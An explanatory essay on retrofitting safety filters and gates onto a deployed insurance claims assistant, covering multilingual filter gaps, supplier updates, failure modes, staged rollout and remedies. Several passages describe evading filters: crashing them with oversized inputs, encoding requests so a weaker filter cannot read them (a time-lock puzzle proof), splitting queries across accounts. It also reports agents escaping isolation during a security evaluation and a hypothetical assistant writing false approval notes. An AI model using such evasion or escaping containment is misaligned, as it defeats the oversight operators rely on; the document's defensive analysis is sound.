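Gaps like this are common. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five openly available systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for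 Tuteliq, a vendor in this field.

Safety filters can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on five English dialects and found that one filter over-blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English by about 28 percentage points. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a guard model flagged fewer than 10 per cent of requests for misinformation in Igbo, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30 to 50 per cent. An insurer that counted only wrongful blocks might mistake weak filtering in Igbo for good service.

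Some of these gaps come from the way developers train their filters. An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only harmful examples into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by also translating matching harmless examples, but the insurer cannot change the training data of a filter it has bought.

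Making the filter less sensitive in Turkish would reduce wrongful blocks but let through more false promises to Turkish speakers. Sabadin and colleagues give the same warning about such adjustments in general. The insurer should probably have a Turkish-speaking handler review held replies quickly until it finds a better filter.

The model clause requires about 3,000 clean conversations. Making the same claim for each language would take about 3,000 in that language, so Turkish speakers alone would need 3,000 Turkish ones. The insurer could collect them fairly easily, but two people would have to read each one. Smaller samples can mislead, because one of the eleven languages will come last by chance even if the filter treats them all equally.

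The readers also need to know the language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), people checked an AI judge's decisions about what counted as a refusal, and the human answer was used when they disagreed. Counting refusals may not be enough. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts, but the clearer difference between languages was that prompts in African languages produced more off-topic or incoherent answers than prompts in English.

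### A supplier that changes the model

A new model from the supplier would not affect the payment gate, but it could weaken the output filter. If the old model wrote "we will pay" and the new one writes "you're covered for the full amount", the filter may miss more false promises even though nobody has changed it.

Such changes can be large. Cacioli cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. An average score can also hide changes. Between the two versions of Llama that Cacioli tested, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the newer version did reliably better on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. It got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. Both versions were small, so the figures may differ for the insurer's model.

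Changing other parts of a supplier's package can have the same effect. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips after someone replaces only the retriever, the software that finds documents for a model to use.

To detect an unannounced change, the insurer could replay the same 200 requests three times every night and compare the results request by request. That would take 600 calls, about 1 per cent of what the assistant handles in a day. If about 10 per cent of the requests got worse, as with Llama, staff would have around 20 to investigate, even if the average had improved. Meanwhile, the insurer could limit the damage by requiring approval for the assistant's payments above €500 instead of €5,000.

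The insurer would do better with a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes, and keeps the old version available for a while. It could then send some requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with open models, using various warning signs to choose the riskiest 10 per cent of requests. No sign worked best for every task and update. Of the three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, because going back to the old model also loses the new one's improvements. The signs also rely on internal data that closed models do not expose.

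### When the wrapper itself fails

Any wrapper will sometimes crash or take too long to answer. It fails open if the assistant carries on without it, and fails closed if the assistant stops. Electric locks involve the same choice. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock, but a bank vault should stay locked.

The payment gate should fail closed, because the insurer can still make a late payment but may never recover a wrong one. The choice is harder for the output filter. Suppose it fails for an hour, during which the assistant writes 2,000 replies, and 1 in 1,000 contains a false promise. Failing open would send about two customers a false promise, while failing closed would make about 1,998 customers wait for a good reply. Failing closed is worth it only if a false promise does at least about a thousand times as much harm as the wait.

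This calculation assumes that the filter fails at random. If customers can crash the filter by uploading an enormous file, and it fails open, they can bypass it whenever they like. Long inputs are a known weakness. HaloGuard can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its developers note that attackers can exploit software that cuts off the rest.

A system that has to keep running can switch to a more limited mode. While the output filter is down, the assistant could send only its fixed messages and pass everything else to claims handlers. A hospital's alarm system can't restrict its output as safely, so if its wrapper crashes, it should let every alarm through and notify staff that the alarms are unfiltered.

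Some failures are hard to notice, such as a filter that keeps running but approves everything. To catch this, the insurer could send the filter a false promise every few minutes and alert staff if the filter approves it.

### From replay to release

The insurer can introduce a new wrapper in stages, starting with the replay and then shadow running it on live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Shadow running can reveal problems that don't show up in old recordings, such as delays on a busy day or questions about a new kind of storm damage. When Qin and colleagues tested upgrades on simulated robots, 40 per cent of the regressions appeared in shadow running but not in isolated tests.

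The third stage is a limited release, because customers and agents can react only to a filter that actually blocks replies. If the insurer turns the filter on for a random 5 per cent of conversations, the filter will cover about 2,500 a day. Handlers review every reply it holds. At the expected false-block rate of 0.5 per cent, they should find about 12 or 13 wrongful blocks a day.

The insurer also needs a rollback trigger, a result that makes it switch the filter off without further discussion. It might set the trigger at 25 wrongful blocks in a day. At the expected rate of wrongful blocks, chance alone would set it off about once in 800 days. If the true rate were 1.5 per cent, the trigger would have about a 99 per cent chance of going off on the first day. Delays, failures of other safeguards and results in each language need separate triggers.

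A staged release has drawbacks. In the robot tests, installing every upgrade immediately gave a task success rate of 73 per cent, but 60 per cent of activations were unsafe by the last of six rounds. With staged checks, the success rate was 67 per cent and no activation was unsafe. Qin and colleagues also tested a gate for new skill versions in their other study, in which a filter stopped the robot from completing any task. The gate rejected all 12 faulty versions they had planted, but also 22.5 per cent of the sound ones. Wrongly rejecting a safety fix leaves people unprotected for longer.

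Rolling back worked in only about 80 per cent of the cases in which the simulated robots' performance drifted after an upgrade, so the insurer should rehearse it. If the law requires the filter, switching it off also puts the insurer in breach. The rollback plan therefore has to include a substitute, such as handlers who read every reply about an unapproved claim until the filter is working again.

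### Who should pay

Suppose the insurer licenses its assistant to 100 smaller insurers, which makes it the provider and them the deployers. If each deployer spent €30,000 on its own filter and tests, the total cost would be €3 million. If the provider built and tested one filter for €200,000, and each deployer spent €3,000 checking it on its own customers' languages and claims, the total would be €500,000. This is a good reason to make the provider responsible for the shared work and the deployers responsible for the checks that need local knowledge.

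The party that sets the filter's cut-off should pay for both kinds of error. A provider that pays the fines for false promises but not the staff who release held letters has a reason to make the filter too strict, while a deployer that pays the staff but not the fines has a reason to make it too lenient. If no single party can pay for both, the contract can limit both error rates, as the model clause does.

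The company that supplies the language model should bear some of the cost of its updates, because it can reduce negative flips in ways that its customers cannot. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes extra training that makes an updated model more consistent with the old one. The training cut the negative flip rate by 40 per cent in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1 to 5 per cent in updates with a large gain in performance. A supplier has little reason to pay for this training if its customers bear the whole cost of retesting their wrappers, but it would have more reason if it had to keep the old version running for three months. Small deployers are unlikely to negotiate such terms, so a regulator may have to require them.

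Customers whose replies the filter wrongly holds have no say in these contracts. A Turkish speaker is unlikely to know that the filter holds her letters 30 times as often as her neighbour's. A rule requiring insurers to publish both error rates for each language would at least let a regulator find out.

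## Risks that added controls cannot address

A wrapper can pass every compatibility test and still be the wrong remedy, for six common reasons. In some of these cases, the insurer's only good options are to use the assistant for fewer tasks or to stop using it.

### Copies that nobody controls

A filter protects people only from the system it is attached to. Suppose a company publishes the weights of an image generator and 10,000 people download them. If the company later learns that the model can undress people in photographs, it can add filters to its own website within days, but the 10,000 copies will work as before. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that open weights cannot provide system-level guardrails on their own. Whoever builds a system on them has to add the guardrails, and someone who wants the images will leave them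 out.

Copies on phones and in cars are less of a problem if the maker can update them remotely, as Tesla did. But some owners refuse updates, and old devices eventually stop getting them.

The best response is to look for a control point later in the process. If the insurer moved the assistant's model onto customers' phones, it could no longer rely on its reply filter, but it would keep the payment gate, because the money still has to leave the insurer's own account. Similarly, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders whichever model helped to design the sequence. This doesn't help when someone can cause harm without anyone else's cooperation, as when a blackmailer makes a fake image at home and sends it privately to the victim.

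EU law partly allows for this limit. Recital 12 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse of image generators. When people get around the safeguards, the provider's response must be reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases. A law can hardly demand more, but providers may end up with the lightest duty for systems whose copies are hardest to control.

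### Harm in small pieces

A filter that checks one reply at a time can miss harm that comes from several replies combined. Suppose a fraudster wants to know which false claims the insurer would pay without a close look. He asks the assistant from one account what evidence a claim for a stolen bicycle needs, from another how quickly small claims go through, and from a third whether handlers phone witnesses. Honest customers ask all of these questions too, so no single reply looks harmful, but together the answers show him how to commit fraud.

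A single answer that seems harmless may be enough to enable harm. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has most of what is needed to make a toxic molecule and asks a model about one chemical reaction. Whether the answer is dangerous depends on what the user already knows, which a filter cannot check.

The insurer can add up requests over time. Suppose it lists 12 questions that would help a fraudster and flags any account that asks five of them in a month. A fraudster with three accounts can ask four questions from each without being flagged. Lowering the limit to three would catch him, but if 1 per cent of the insurer's 100,000 customers ask three of the questions each month for honest reasons, staff would also have to check those 1,000 people. Linking accounts that share a device or bank details works better, because the insurer would then count all 12 of his questions together.

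Even then, a fraudster could put half of his questions to another insurer's assistant. The two companies could compare logs, but they would be sharing many honest customers' conversations to catch a few fraudsters. Unequal treatment of groups can also be seen only in combined data, but one company's own records may be enough to detect it.

### A filter weaker than the model

A filter as capable as the model it protects might double the cost of every reply, and an operator who had a trustworthy model that capable could use it in place of the untrusted one. So a filter usually has much less computing power than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference.

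*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on prompt filters. For any program that writes innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, the sender multiplies two secret primes to get *n* and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, the remainder after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and dividing by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes is assumed to have to do the squarings one after another, so adding computers doesn't help.

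The sender can take a shortcut. With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The sender instead multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. Since 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the sender needs only 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of random-looking bits. The attacker then feeds these bits, in place of random numbers, to a program that makes random choices as it writes innocent prompts. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle,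 so it can do little better than guess.

All this assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. Ball and colleagues also have versions that defeat much stronger filters, whose running time can be anything that counts as efficient in theory. Those versions rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they work only if the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own.

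For output filters, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose replies contain hidden puzzles, and they define a reply's harm by the message inside its puzzle. No efficient filter can pick out the harmful replies, even with more time than the model had. But it is hard to think of a real harm that depends on a message nobody could practically read, and they acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A filter that can check the approval record can fairly easily recognise a false promise of payment, so this theorem gives the insurer little reason to give up on its own filter.

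The theorem about prompts shows that a troublesome model exists, though Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may be contrived. It does not show that ordinary filters fail, and it gives no miss rate for any filter in use. The proof rules out only a single method of building fast filters that works on every possible model, so their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety goes beyond it.

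They reply that weaknesses that looked contrived in cryptography have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. More direct evidence came in October 2025, when Fairoze and colleagues reported getting past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots by encoding requests in ways that the main model could decode but a lightweight filter could not.

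More computing power would not remove every limit. The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any text. A filter that never blocks a harmless text or lets a forbidden one through exists exactly when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for a rule against writing programs that would ever delete a customer's file, for the same reason that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. Every filter for that rule will therefore misjudge infinitely many texts, and a filter that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many harmless ones.

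Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. They recommend that such rules specify a tolerated error rate for a particular use and adversary. The model clause specifies a rate and a use but no adversary.

One way to close the gap is to monitor the model's internal state, as one of Anthropic's classifiers does. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that a hidden instruction has already affected the model by the time an external filter checks the reply. Ball's theorem doesn't cover detectors that read the internal state, but that doesn't prove they work, and only the supplier could install one.

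The insurer still has its payment gate, which can hold a €40,000 transfer without decoding the prompt. But the gate cannot prevent harm caused by words alone, and covering every action with such controls is difficult.

### Routes around the wrapper

Suppose the assistant can write notes in claim files. It writes "approved by phone" in one of them, and a handler who trusts the note pays €8,000 from the accounts program. The gate on the assistant's payment tool cannot block this payment, because the handler made it without using that tool.

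Software can also find access routes that its operators meant to block. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR described the incident in its August 2026 investigation.

The best defence is to control all access to a resource, not just one path to it. The insurer could require every payment from the bank account to have an approval record that the assistant cannot write, whichever program or person requests the payment. Computer security specialists have called checking every access to a resource "complete mediation" since the 1970s. The insurer could also remove passwords, network access and tools that the assistant doesn't need. This would make the assistant less useful, but the insurer wouldn't need to filter the use of tools it had removed.

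An inventory of routes lists only the ones somebody has thought of, and people remain a route even when everyone knows they are one. Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step is real oversight only if someone has the information, time and authority to challenge the result. A handler who approves 300 payments in an eight-hour day, for example, has about a minute and a half for each.

### Faults inside the model

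The supplier's model may have memorised the phone number of someone who once posted it online. If the insurer adds a filter that blocks the number, customers will no longer see it, but the model will still contain it. Bogen and colleagues call hiding the number from customers "suppression" and taking it out of the model "removal", and argue that neither can substitute for the other.

Suppression can miss the number if the model spells it out in words or gives it in two halves. The insurer also has to keep this private number on file in order to recognise it in the assistant's answers.

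Training data is hard to remove from a model because the weights mix together traces of a great many documents. Nobody can cleanly separate those traces, so there is no single record to delete. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch without the data, but this is often too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods that approximate retraining mostly don't carry over to generative AI.

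Even a retrained model may produce what its developers left out of the training data. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but it did include people's own photographs in which he appears. Similarly, a model trained without any of a person's data may still compromise their privacy by inferring an illness from what it learned about similar people and from details in a user's prompt.

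Later research has made suppression look even weaker. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from several commercial systems, in some cases only after bypassing the safeguards.

Whether a filter is enough depends on what the law protects. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links from people who searched for a name, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. A filter can meet that kind of duty, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators judge suppression by whether the company took reasonable steps. A law may instead forbid holding a copy at all, and courts have differed on whether a model holds one. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled, subject to appeal, that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models counted as copies in their own right. A week earlier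 a London court had ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the works it was trained on. If a court finds that the weights contain a copy, an output filter cannot make the model lawful, and only the supplier can change the model.

### A system that is bad at its task

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

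*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, and 6,128 of those alerts were false.

A hospital might want to filter the alerts, since nurses who get so many false ones may stop paying attention. Suppose somebody built a perfect filter that removed every false alert and kept every correct one:

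| | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 843 | 1,709 | 6,128 |
| Model with a perfect alert filter | 843 | 1,709 | 0 |

A filter would leave nurses with far less to do, but it would not help the 1,709 patients for whom the system produced nothing, because a filter acts only on a system's output.

The cause was what Epic had built the model to predict. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model had partly learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. When the Michigan researchers removed scores from after that moment, the area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the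 chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A hospital can retrofit the system by lowering the score at which the model raises an alert, which restores some of the missing warnings. But if the model ranks patients poorly, most of the extra alerts will be false. Nurses could also catch some of the missed cases by screening every patient themselves, but they would then be doing the work the model was meant to do.

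Using the model in fewer places might help more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where patients were sicker. The researchers thought such models might be most useful where sepsis is less common.

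Epic eventually replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the second version to November 2022. It uses a different method, a clinical definition of sepsis, and training on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions at four health systems, with 227,091 patient visits in all:

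| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Replacing the sepsis model made its alerts more accurate, which no alert filter could have done. The new version is still far from good, since at least 74 per cent of the patients it flagged at that cut-off did not have sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but, as Wong and colleagues note, could not make them more accurate. Changing the score that triggers an alert isn't simple either. The cut-off that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it intended.

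### Is a partial retrofit always better than nothing?

The insurer should install a filter that stops six out of ten false promises and causes almost no other problems, as long as nothing else changes.

False assurance from a control can lead to more harm. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month about unapproved claims and makes 20 false promises in them. The filter cuts that to 8. Reassured, managers let the assistant handle three times as many conversations, and the number of false promises rises to 24. The filter still works as well as it did in testing, but the assistant now misleads more customers than it did without the filter.

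A retrofit can also delay a replacement. If the insurer would have replaced the unfiltered assistant after six months, customers would have received 120 false promises in that time. If the insurer instead keeps the assistant for two years because of the filter, they will receive 192. But if nothing better will be available for two years anyway, the filter reduces the total from 480 to 192. The value of a partial retrofit therefore depends heavily on what the operator would otherwise have done, which outsiders rarely know and the operator may not know either.

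There isn't much direct evidence on how often operators of AI systems behave this way. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. This shows that replacement can be slow, but not that alert silencing or any other retrofit caused the delay. In a partly comparable case, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety features in cars by taking more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. Later research on seat belts mostly found that such effects were small. The fear of false assurance is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to reject a safeguard that tests well.

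Blocking replies can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues warn that a strict filter may hold back information that people need to recognise a danger. If the insurer's filter held every reply that mentioned money, a family with a flooded house might not learn until the next day that their policy pays for a hotel.

Withdrawing a system can also harm patients. In the Michigan study, the first sepsis model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients with an alert. Switching the model off would have removed a warning that might have helped them. Nurses with 6,128 fewer false alerts to check might have found some of those patients themselves, but nobody tested this. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently for a cleaner comparison, because they depended on the models for patient care.

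Dependence like this grows the longer a system stays in use, so a regulator that accepts a partial retrofit should attach conditions. A cap on the number of conversations would limit the harm from false assurance, and a fixed date for replacing the system or justifying it again would limit the delay. The insurer should also keep enough trained handlers to cope if it has to switch the assistant off.

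### Choosing between the remedies

The alternatives to a retrofit are to restrict the system to fewer tasks or users, replace it, or withdraw it even if nothing equivalent is ready.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofit | The harm passes through a control point, and tests show that the wrapper stops enough of it | People trust the system more than they should |
| Restricted use | The system works acceptably for some tasks or users | The limits loosen over time |
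| Replacement | The fault is in the model or in its ability, and something better has passed local tests | The new system brings new errors |
| Withdrawal | The use is banned, or does more harm than people would suffer without it | People lose a service they depend on |

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems* gives US justice agencies a procedure for making this choice. Agencies start with systems that affect people's liberty, put them under surveillance, or have already led to complaints, errors or lawsuits. Systems whose contracts are about to expire come soon after, which is sensible because leaving a supplier usually costs least then.

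The agency then assesses each system as if it were new and asks whether it would approve the system today. This is a good question because it gives a system no credit for being there already. The answer leads to one of four outcomes:

| Result of the assessment | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Passes with its current safeguards | Records the findings and keeps monitoring |
| Passes only with more safeguards | Sets a timetable for them and, if necessary, changes the contract |
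| Would fall into the "Generally Avoid" category if proposed today | Looks for alternatives and plans a move to one; if there are none, adds the maximum safeguards and renews the contract only after review by its leadership |
| Is prohibited | Stops using it and plans for the work it did |

The third outcome is weak because an agency that finds no alternative may keep a system it would never have bought, and the guidance does not define "maximum safeguards". For a system like the first sepsis model, even a long list of safeguards could fail to prevent most of the harm. The agency should also have to compare keeping the system with having no system. The Council on Criminal Justice does require a record of who approved the decision, under what conditions, and when the next assessment is due, which at least makes it harder to keep a poor system by default.

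Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, if a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. In the Act, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while a recall also covers taking a system out of service or disabling it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. That is very little time to build and test a wrapper, so an operator without one ready will probably have to suspend the system while building one.

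The Commission's AI Office can also order withdrawal or recall for the systems it supervises. If a national authority asks it to act against one of them, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Article 79 probably does not apply to the insurer's pricing tool while the tool is exempt, though other laws might allow an authority to stop it.

US authorities have ordered companies to delete models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial-recognition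 system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use such technology for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

Deleting a model deals with a fault inside it, which suppression cannot do, and stops a company from profiting from data it should not have had. But a deletion order binds only the companies it names, so it does little about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Deletion also takes the model away from customers who did nothing wrong.

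### The decision on the claims assistant

If the insurer asked whether it would approve the claims assistant today, the answer would differ from task to task.

A retrofit is enough for payments, the easiest case, because a gate on the bank account covers every route to the money as long as the assistant cannot write approval records. The assistant can keep handling letters about unapproved claims if its filter passes the test in the model clause. If the filter fails, the insurer can restrict the assistant to fixed messages for those claims.

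Advice about what a policy covers is harder to control. Suppose staff check 1,000 conversations with customers whose homes have flooded and whose policies pay for a hotel, and find that the assistant mentioned the hotel cover in only 400. The other 600 customers missed information they needed, much like the sepsis patients whose alerts never came. A filter for false statements would have blocked nothing in those conversations, because everything the assistant said was true.

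A simple retrofit for this one benefit is to attach the same notice about hotels to every reply about a flood, without working out who needs it. The insurer cannot do that for several hundred benefits, because customers would not read a letter that listed them all. A wrapper that selected the right benefits for each customer would have to understand the policies better than the assistant does, so building one would amount to replacing the assistant. The insurer should therefore move coverage advice to claims handlers and begin testing other systems.

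The supplier's model may also contain personal data. The insurer can block the numbers it knows about and ask the supplier what it has done about the rest. If the law requires the data to be removed and the supplier cannot remove it, the insurer needs another model.

The plan fails on the night of a big storm, when 1,000 customers call and ten handlers are on duty. If each call takes 15 minutes, the handlers can answer 40 an hour, and the last customer waits about 25 hours. An assistant that mentions the hotel to 40 per cent of people is better than that. The insurer could keep it for such nights in a restricted form that records the damage, sends the hotel notice and adds the customer to the handlers' queue, but gives no other coverage advice. In the decision record, the insurer should state who may switch this mode on and how long it may run. It should also set a date by which either a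 tested replacement must take over coverage advice or the insurer must have hired enough handlers to do without one.
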